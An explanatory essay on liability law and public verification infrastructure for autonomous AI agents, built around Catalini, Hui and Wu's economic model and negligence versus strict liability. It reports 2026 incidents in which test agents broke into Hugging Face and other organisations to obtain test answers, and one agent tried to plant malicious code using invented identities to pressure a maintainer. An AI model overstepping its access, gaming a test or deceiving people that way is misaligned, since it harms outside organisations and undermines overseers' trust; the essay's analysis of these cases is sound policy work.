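# Liability for autonomous AI agents and verification infrastructure as a public good

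## The problem and the two proposals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, buying things or sending messages, with little human direction. For example, a system that picks a flight, pays for it and emails the ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists flights is not. The developer is the company that builds the underlying AI model, such as OpenAI, which builds the GPT models. The deployer is the company that puts an agent to work in its own business or in a product, such as a travel site that runs a booking assistant on one of those models.

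Companies can deploy agents faster than anyone can check what the agents do, and part of the resulting harm falls on outsiders. Proposals to address this often combine two remedies. Liability law would make developers and deployers pay for the harm. Public funding would supply the data and tests needed to check agents. Both ideas became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when agents under test at two leading AI companies entered the computer systems of other organisations.

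### The incidents of 2026

In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords that give access to other services. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads. It had reported the breach to law enforcement and was still investigating whether customers' or partners' data was affected. It did not know whose AI model had powered the attack.

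On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had carried out the intrusion while it was running them with reduced safeguards in an internal test of hacking ability. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took answers from its production database. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other online services during the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that this update came out alongside a 23-page account by Hugging Face. By 27 August, OpenAI had released its own report, which Underhill (2026) covered in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

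For the five days between the two announcements, the public knew of a victim but no potential defendant. Hugging Face, the victim, meanwhile incurred costs as it rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists, and advised its users to change their access tokens and review their accounts. Neither company gave a figure for these costs in its announcement.

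Other organisations did not notice when AI models broke into their systems. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own hacking tests. On 30 July it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review covered more than 141,000 transcripts, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), and Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen sensitive information. Press accounts differ on what the three organisations knew. Xinhua reported that two of them were unaware until Anthropic notified them. According to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, none had detected the activity, and Anthropic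 had yet to contact one of them when it published. On either account, at least two victims missed the intrusion. Victims cannot sue over a harm they do not know about, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on the courts.

A government laboratory had similar trouble, which shows that moving tests from companies to a public body does not by itself make them safe. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the state, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent escaped, but AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting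 it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", and its monitoring detected the activity only after the fact.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, some on the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. For instance, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions on data behind a fee. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. One of the disclosed actions was a fake tip to police, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

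The incidents show that an agent whose only goal is to pass a test can harm a third party, and that the company running it may find out late. They don't establish how often agents cause harm in ordinary commercial use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company's models in the July cases and the British one were running without their usual cyber safeguards. In a follow-up of 9 September, Anthropic put two newer models through a simulated replay of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company called concerning, and only after stating that their environment was simulated.

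### Checking agents, and who bears the cost

Verification means checking that an agent did what its user intended and did no hidden harm. Someone who saw only the score in OpenAI's July test could have mistaken stolen answers for skill, so verification required finding out where the answers came from.

That takes ground truth, meaning reliable records of what happened or what the right answer was, so that someone can check an agent's work against them. Hugging Face's investigators used a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity. But good records are of limited use to a company without access to tools for reading them. The investigators had AI read the log, which cut days of work to hours, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack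 from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

An external cost is harm that an activity causes to people who don't benefit from it. Hugging Face's clean-up work is an example, because the test benefited OpenAI.

Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose an agent handles hospital appointments without trouble in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, and in the remaining run destroys records that cost $50 million to restore. The average loss is $5,000 a run, but a manager who watches 500 runs has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no loss and may well conclude that the agent is safe. The malicious code in the British test was a near miss of this sort, because other people would have used the open-source project.

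### The proposals of Catalini, Hui and Wu

In February 2026, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu combined the two remedies in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) In their formal model, the cost of having a machine do a task falls quickly as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time and experience. Companies therefore have reason to deploy agents they have not checked, keep the gains and leave much of the risk to others. The economists call this accumulating hidden risk a "Trojan Horse" externality, or external cost. It covers both sudden accidents and slow damage, such as accumulating security flaws and fading trust in institutions.

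They propose that governments respond by "implementing liability regimes that internalize tail risks", which means making the company that creates a risk carry its cost. A company that has to pay for its agent's failures can save money by checking the agent. In the hospital example, a check that costs $1,000 a run and always catches the failure is well worth buying for a deployer that expects to owe the full $50 million. A deployer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm will skip the check, because it would reduce the deployer's expected liability by only $500 a run.

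Catalini and colleagues would require commercial agents above a set level of autonomy to carry financial guarantees in proportion to their scale and potential harm. These could take the form of compulsory insurance or capital requirements that rise with a company's risk. They would also offer safe harbours, which protect a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The conditions they suggest include independent audits and a reliable way of undoing an agent's actions. They concede that the side effects of systems close to AGI "may be fundamentally uninsurable by private capital".

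They call for "treating verification infrastructure and ground truth as foundational public goods". A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. A published list of the ways agents have failed comes close, since any number of companies can read it. Whoever compiles such a list pays the full cost and gets a fraction of the benefit, so the market produces too few of them. A company that does keep one has reason to treat it as a trade secret, and its competitors repeat the same errors.

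Catalini and colleagues propose that governments fund certified datasets, registries of outcomes in each sector, standard test software and open formats for audits. Governments would also subsidise independent specialists who probe widely used systems for weaknesses and publish what they find. In critical sectors, companies would have to use compatible formats for audits and incident reports, so that lessons from one failure carry over to the next. Catalini and colleagues favour using blockchains to share safety data, but the rest of the proposal does not depend on this.

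The liability scheme relies on the public data. An insurer cannot set a premium for an agent without knowing how often such agents fail and what the failures cost, so the economists make standard incident reports and auditable records a precondition of insurance. But they also urge companies to build "proprietary failure logs" and to treat such data as a competitive advantage. These positions are in tension but don't quite contradict each other, because the economists argue for public funding on the grounds that private interest leads companies to hoard data. Still, a public registry would have to obtain the records that companies have most reason to guard.

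Catalini and colleagues aim their scheme at deployers and their guarantees at commercial agents. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and the agents were not serving a customer. A requirement limited to commercial agents could also miss the case that did most to bring the subject to public attention.

Both remedies are old. Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities with external costs in the 1920s, and in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) the legal scholar Guido Calabresi treated accident law as a way to keep down the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Later economists of tort law, the law of compensation for harm, worked out when the threat of damages makes people take the right amount of care. Paul Samuelson gave the modern account of public goods in 1954; the standard examples are lighthouses and national defence. Catalini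 and colleagues add the claim that checking work, rather than doing it, is becoming the scarce part of production, which would make these remedies far more important than they have been for ordinary software.

### Liability in Washington

The liability half of the programme already has a powerful supporter. On 15 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down and had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Bessent told the committee that the AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and should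 not get one. That seems to overstate Amodei's request, since permission to hold conversations would not excuse anyone from paying for harm. Bessent's description fits OpenAI better, because it had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

A week later he applied the principle to the July breach. He said in a television interview that the breach was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that the government would not take over that responsibility (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). His word "creators" suggests developers, while Catalini and colleagues refer to deployers. Which of the two is held liable changes who has reason to take care.

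Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, wrote that by October the administration was relying on the threat of lawsuits rather than new rules. Legal experts doubted that current law covers an agent acting on its own, and members of Congress had drafted bills to extend it. The White House's AI task force had also told companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Those reports would supply some of the failure data that the public-goods proposal calls for. The Treasury already helps oversee one shared facility, a clearinghouse named Gold Eagle, which coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes but does not cover the conduct of agents.

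The main doubt about liability is that a company may never pay for a loss that exceeds its assets or that nobody traces to it. The main doubt about public provision is that failure records and tests may not be public goods, because their owners can restrict access to them or sell them.

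## Why companies deploy agents they have not verified

A company that puts an unchecked agent to work may simply have done its sums. That is the view of Catalini and colleagues, whose argument has four premises:

1. For a growing range of tasks, an agent costs less than a person.
2. Checking the agent's work takes skilled human time, which more computing power does not make cheaper.
3. Some of the unchecked work does harm.
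4. The company expects to pay for only part of that harm.

If all four premises hold, companies will leave unchecked some work that they would check if they bore the full cost of its failures. The economists express each premise as a quantity, so a reader can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

### Two costs and four zones

In the model, tasks range from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). The cost to automate a task is c_A = i/K, where K stands for computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. A company automates a task when c_A is below w, the wage it would pay a person to do it.

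The cost to verify a task is c_H = w·t/S, where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes to learn whether the result is good, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code doesn't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. If the wage is $100 an hour, t is ten hours and S is 2, verification costs $500. A checker with twice the experience would reduce that to $250 at the same wage. But she may charge more, and if pay rises faster than experience, the most experienced checkers make verification more expensive.

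The economists charge a full wage for waiting time because, they argue, someone carries the risk of an undetected error throughout that time. The charge seems odd, since nobody pays an auditor to sit by for three years. It also makes exposure to loss part of the cost of checking, although liability is supposed to price that exposure too.

The verification budget, B, is the most the company will pay to check a task. Each task falls into one of four zones, depending on how its two costs compare with w and B.

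| | A check costs less than B | A check costs B or more |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent costs less than a worker** | Safe industrial zone: agents do the work and the company checks it | Runaway risk zone: agents do the work and nobody checks it |
| **An agent costs as much as a worker, or more** | Artisan zone: people do the work, and others can judge it cheaply | Pure tacit zone: people do the work, and judging it is expensive |

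Routine code with good automatic tests belongs in the safe zone. Advice on corporate strategy is a candidate for the runaway risk zone, because an agent can write a persuasive plan in minutes, but the company may not know for years whether the plan was good.

As K grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. This growth does not bring any checks within budget, and it may push some out of budget, because junior staff gain experience by doing the routine work that agents take over. In the model, experience settles at S = (T_m + T_sim)/d, where T_m is time spent on routine work, T_sim is time spent practising in simulations and d is the rate at which experience fades. If agents halve the routine work and nobody sets up simulations, S eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which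 reported a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The finding fits the mechanism, but employment is not a direct measure of people's ability to check agents.

### From unchecked work to harm

Three more quantities determine the harm. L_a is the amount of work that agents do. The verifiable share, s_v, is the fraction of that work that the company can afford to check. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents do what people intend. Unverified harm is

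X = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work, the company checks 70 per cent of it, and the agents' alignment, τ, is 0.9. Then 300 hours go unchecked, and a tenth of those, 30 hours, serve a purpose people did not intend. Harm falls to zero if the agents are perfectly aligned or the company checks everything.

The formula overstates the benefit of checking, because it assumes that a check removes all the harm in the work it covers. It also measures harm by the amount of misdirected work, so an hour spent filling in the wrong form counts as much as an hour spent deleting a hospital's records.

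### The company's choice

Checking costs the company C(B), and each unit of harm costs it ℓ. The price ℓ includes anything that makes harm expensive for the company, such as damages, insurance premiums or a lost reputation. If X is in dollars, ℓ is the internalised share, the fraction of the harm it causes that a company expects to pay for. Taking the amount of agent work as given, the company chooses B to minimise

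C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s_v(B))L_a

A slightly larger budget adds C′(B) to the cost of checking. It also brings an extra share of the work, s_v′(B), within reach of a check, which reduces the expected payments for harm by ℓ(1 − τ)L_a·s_v′(B). The total is lowest where the two are equal:

C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L_a·s_v′(B)

The company keeps spending on checks until another dollar would save only a dollar in payments. It checks more when ℓ rises or when its agents do more work, and less when the agents are better aligned.

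For example, suppose the costs of checking different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the company checks every task whose check costs less than B. It then checks a share s_v = B of the work and spends C = B²/2. Let the harm if the company checks nothing, (1 − τ)L_a, be 0.8. Since C′(B) = B and s_v′(B) = 1, the company sets B = 0.8ℓ.

| Price of harm to the company (ℓ) | Budget (B) | Spending on checks | Harm | Spending plus harm |
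|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A company that pays for only a quarter of the harm its agents cause prevents just a fifth of that harm. A company that pays for all of it still leaves harm of 0.16, which is reasonable because checking the remaining work would cost another 0.18, more than the harm it would prevent.

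In the same example, better training can increase harm. Suppose it halves (1 − τ)L_a to 0.4 while the company still pays for all the harm. The company cuts its budget to 0.4, and harm rises from 0.16 to 0.24. Society is still better off because spending plus harm falls from 0.48 to 0.32, so more harm from safer agents would not by itself prove that liability had failed. The increase in harm depends on the cost curve and on a high ℓ (at ℓ = 0.25, harm falls from 0.64 to 0.36).

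The example fixes the amount of agent work. In the economists' fuller version, the company also chooses this amount, so liability can also lead it to deploy fewer agents. The fuller version also includes revenue, which depends partly on how much of the work is verified. A company therefore has some reason to check work even when ℓ is zero, as long as its customers can tell which work has been checked and will pay more for it.

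Buyers may not be able to tell verified agents from unverified ones. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a market in which AI can produce convincing certificates of quality. Authentic and fraudulent goods then sell at the same price, so honest sellers earn nothing extra. George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using the example of used-car buyers who cannot spot the bad cars. When the victim is outside the transaction, as Hugging Face was in July, customers' willingness to pay for verification does not protect it. Catalini and colleagues add that one company's checking also helps others, through shared tools and precedents, which gives each company a further reason to check too little.

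### Tail risk is missing from the equations

Catalini and colleagues warn of "catastrophic tail risks". They cite precedents in which sudden losses followed a period when the figures looked fine. These include the Flash Crash of 2010, when liquidity in US shares vanished within minutes, and the 2021 collapse of the house-buying business of the property company Zillow, whose pricing algorithm had overvalued homes.

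The model subtracts harm from the economy's capital as a smooth flow, like wear on a machine, and X has no probability distribution. The hospital agent, whose rare failure costs $50 million, is therefore equivalent in the model to an agent that wastes $5,000 on every run, although a manager would notice the wasteful one within a day. The company in the model also pays ℓX however large X becomes, because it cannot go bankrupt.

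The model supports the claim that companies check too little when they pay for too little of the harm. It gives no reason to think the problem is worse for rare, very large losses than for small, frequent ones. For that, ℓ, the share of the harm a company pays for, would have to fall as the loss grows, for example because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

Catalini and colleagues promise a fuller formal treatment of several parts of their paper, including the company's choice, in an updated version. That version seems not to have appeared by July 2026. In May, IDEAS, an index of economics papers, still gave February as the date of the last revision, and in July a page at MIT still listed the work as a working paper.

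Commentators have mostly repeated the argument without testing it. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, called it a "fun paper" in his newsletter, *Import AI 447*. The magazine Farsight complained that it "fails its titular promise of simplicity" but praised its clarity about the problems of AI at scale. No detailed critique seems to have been published. The nearest thing to a rival is an earlier model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), in which computing power eventually takes over every task that growth depends on. If checking is one of those tasks, it will not limit agents for ever.

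### Does checking have to lag behind?

In mathematics, checking has kept pace with automation. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading one line every ten seconds would take more than five years without sleep. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*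 (2026). More computing power makes this kind of checking cheaper, just as it makes automation cheaper.

Catalini and colleagues allow for such cases. They list mathematical proofs and protein structures under "easy verification", where checking an answer is far easier than understanding how the machine found it. But they also settle part of the dispute by definition. Once a check becomes mechanical, like a test that code must pass, they count it as execution rather than verification, so human time limits verification however capable computers become. The practical question is how much checking people still have to do once machines have done what they can.

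Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly, in advance, what counts as success. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. The user of a booking agent can specify some things just as exactly, such as that the flight lands before noon and costs under $400, but nobody knows how to specify "and did no hidden harm" that way. OpenAI's July test also had a mechanical check, a score that stolen answers could satisfy. Hard limits help with some harms. For example, a $500 cap on payments limits one kind of loss without anyone having to read a log.

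Commercial software lies between these extremes. Programs can test part of it, people traditionally read the rest, and companies keep records of who read what. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output, counted in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

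The reviewers did not speed up to match. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the surge, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is good evidence that careful human attention is hard to scale. When attention ran short, this company let more code through without a human reader.

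The company was an enthusiastic adopter with no limits on its spending on AI tools, so others may have changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more ground, using the public code of 224 organisations working on AI, and its results are more mixed. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of it. Among the contributors that the paper calls fleet operators, the rate dropped below 30 per cent. It was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

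In security research, AI models can find possible software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its strongest models so that they can find and repair such flaws. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. By 8 October, the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and its staff had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic named its "human capacity to validate these findings" as the bottleneck.

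Few of the security flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing are recorded as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 findings. The ledger listed 7,349 of them, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, 217 were fixed, 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers but did not yet count as fixed, and 193 had yet to be reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the total had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, while the number of fixes had grown by 15.

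These figures need some care because VulnCheck sells security services and openly criticizes Anthropic, and because the ledger covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. A flaw can also stay unfixed after it has been checked, since a maintainer may accept that it is real but have no time to repair it. The large gap between 29,000 candidates and 6,000 reviews is therefore the better measure of how much goes unverified.

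Anthropic responded by offering projects a faster route, described in its *OSS Scanner*. Maintainers who sign up receive the model's reports without human review and sort them themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault, he had analysed 34 of them by early November and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The scheme is voluntary, and Anthropic intends it for projects that already keep up with their verified reports. Still, when a company sends out unchecked work, someone else has to check it, and here that job falls to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

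### AI systems checking AI systems

The obvious solution is to have AI do the checking. The company that He and colleagues studied did this on a large scale, raising the share of changes with an automated review from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that only undid earlier ones fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

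That is encouraging, though He and colleagues treat it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss security flaws, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, since approvals without comment probably catch few problems, or the damage may not have appeared yet. Catalini and colleagues expect unverified work to look fine until it fails, so a year without visible failures is not evidence for or against their theory.

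*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that the most common use of AI in review was to understand a change or guide the developer's own review, at about 79 per cent. Between 39 and 46 per cent had it draft comments under human supervision, and only 13 to 23 per cent let it comment on its own. Using AI to guide a human reviewer reduces the work of verification and leaves the judgement with a person.

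The economists object to leaving people out of the checking. They expect companies to switch to AI checkers because these get cheaper as computing power does. They call the result a false-confidence trap, because an agent and a checker built in the same way will have the same blind spots. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 5 per cent of its tasks, a checker that misses a tenth of those mistakes lets through 0.5 per cent of all tasks with a harmful mistake. If shared blind spots make it miss 60 per cent of the mistakes, that figure rises to 3 per cent, and a second checker of the same kind adds little. In the worked example with full liability, the company checks 80 per cent of the work and expects harm of 0.16. If its checks catch only 40 per cent of the harm in the work they cover, the true expected harm is 0.54.

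The model represents this with a multiplier, κ, on the speed at which alignment decays. Catalini and colleagues assume that κ is much larger than 1 but do not estimate it. The equation is also flawed because it applies κ to the measured gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check, which cheap AI checks close. Once that gap is zero, the predicted decay stops, however large κ is. The argument holds only if the true gap stays open while the measured one closes. The economists describe this in words, but their equations have only one gap.

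There is evidence that different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the checker from a rival developer is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The models in that comparison are now old, and answering test questions is different from auditing an agent, so the 60 per cent figure may not apply to today's checkers.

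Shared errors do more damage when an agent makes many attempts and a checker picks the best, because the search also finds bad answers that the checker rates highly. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) quantifies this effect. If reaching a given quality takes N attempts with a perfect checker, it takes N^(1/ρ²) with an imperfect one, where ρ is the correlation between the imperfect checker's scores and the truth. With ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 4, so 10 attempts become 10,000. In the paper's small laboratory systems, checkers that had learned to recognise good answers failed under this kind of search, and an adversary could exploit them.

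The remedy was to check some of the claims against real outcomes and retrain the checker on the results. This reversed the adversary's exploit, and the checker became steadily more reliable as more claims were checked this way. The paper's extension of this result to open-ended work is a conjecture. Its systems were the smallest that could show the effect, and an alarm meant to detect a drifting checker failed its first test.

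## Negligence or strict liability

Liability law can make companies pay for more of the harm their agents cause, but how much more depends on what a victim has to prove.

Under negligence, a company is liable only for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. If an agent destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show that the company behind the agent had done something a reasonably careful company would not, such as skipping a standard test, and that this caused the loss. Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The law professor Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that these are uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when done carefully. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example.

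Product-defect liability lies between negligence and strict liability. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw introduced while making a product, such as a faulty sensor in one car, and the maker is liable even if it was not at fault. A design defect affects every unit, and the maker is generally liable only if it could reasonably have made the product safer, a test close to negligence. Makers must also warn users of dangers. Most harmful AI outputs come from training rather than faulty parts, so courts would usually treat them as design defects. A victim who persuades a court that an agent is a product may therefore still have to argue about what the developer should have done differently.

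In the United States, negligence is the only standard that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software and AI systems (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, 2025). Victims do not have to prove fault, but they still have to show a defect.

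### What each standard makes a company do

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave courts a test for reasonable care, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

cost of precaution < fall in probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a company plans to deploy an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. A $2 million monitoring system would halve that chance. The system reduces the expected loss by $5 million (half of 1 per cent of $1 billion), so leaving it out is negligent.

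Either standard gives the company a reason to buy the system. Under strict liability, spending $2 million saves it $5 million in expected damages. Under negligence, the same spending eliminates the entire $10 million it would otherwise expect to owe.

The system leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of the loss, or another $5 million in expected losses. The company bears these under strict liability, but the victims bear them under negligence because the company took reasonable care. Suppose the deployment earns the company $4 million after the cost of the system.

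| | Outsiders gain nothing | Outsiders gain $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Company's expected gain under negligence** | $4 million, so it deploys | $4 million, so it deploys |
| **Company's expected gain under strict liability** | −$1 million, so it does not deploy | −$1 million, so it does not deploy |
| **Society's expected gain from deployment** | −$1 million | $2 million |

In the first column, negligence allows a deployment that does more harm than good. In the second column, strict liability deters a worthwhile deployment, because the company pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit.

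The economist Steven Shavell proved the general version of the first column in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Let v(n) be the value of n deployments, c the amount the company spends on care for each one, and h(c) the expected harm from each. The best level of care, c*, minimizes c + h(c). Society gains from further deployments until the value of one more, v′(n), falls to c* + h(c*). A strictly liable company pays both costs, so it stops at that point. A company under negligence takes care c* to avoid liability, then continues until v′(n) falls to c*, so it also makes every deployment that is worth more than the cost of care but less than the cost of care and expected harm together.

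Ramakrishnan imagines a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. If he drives carefully and is sued for negligence, few judges would let a jury ask whether the view was worth the added danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he would have to consider that himself, because he would be liable for any harm he caused even if he drove carefully.

Shavell's result assumes that courts measure care and harm correctly, that the company can pay, and that victims can do little to protect themselves. The last assumption is often false for software. A hospital that expects full compensation for lost records has less reason to keep backups, unless the law reduces damages for careless victims. Shavell also found that no liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity.

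The result also changes the meaning of ℓ, the price the company pays for harm in Catalini and colleagues' model. In the earlier worked example, a company under a perfectly enforced negligence rule would spend the same 0.32 on checks as one that pays for all harm, but it would pay for none of the remaining 0.16 in harm. Agent work would therefore look cheaper to the company than it is.

Which rule does more damage depends on the size of the outside benefits, as the second column of the table shows. With $5 million of remaining harm and $3 million of outside benefits, society gains from any deployment that earns the company more than $2 million. Strict liability wrongly stops deployments that earn between $2 million and $5 million, while negligence wrongly allows those that earn less than $2 million. If profits are spread evenly between zero and $5 million, strict liability does more damage.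 Negligence would do more if the outside benefits were below $2.5 million, half of the remaining harm. Neither side of the debate seems to have estimated both the remaining harm and the outside benefits for AI agents.

### The proposals for strict liability

Weil is the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's summary of a talk he gave at Harvard, lists strict liability as the first part of his framework, alongside compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

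Weil's argument against negligence, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, builds on Shavell's. Weil observes that negligence cases depend on whether the defendant left out some precaution. If a model causes harm through behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, no such precaution exists. A careful developer of a dangerous model then escapes liability, even if it should not have released the model.

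Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release of a model itself negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case, Lord Reid wrote that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

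He is right that the law allows such a finding, but his examples are extreme. A drug that nobody should take is an easy case. The deployment in the worked example earns $4 million and causes $5 million in expected harm, and to find it negligent a court would need good estimates of both figures and of any benefit to outsiders. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only the size of the actual loss, and the company does the forecasting.

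The most detailed recent proposal is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises it. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with no need for victims to prove negligence or a defect. The harm would have to reach at least one of four thresholds, in a single event or over any 12 months:

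- more than 100 deaths
- more than 500 serious injuries
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause harm on that scale. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted on its own. The bill would also ban forced arbitration, allow class actions and let victims sue up to six years after discovering an injury. Existing law would continue to apply below the thresholds. On the facts reported so far, none of the incidents of 2026 would qualify, so Hugging Face would have to sue OpenAI under existing law.

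Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) proposes a federal scheme for ordinary accidents, modelled on workers' compensation. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault. Victims would receive scheduled payments from an administrative body and give up their right to sue under state law.

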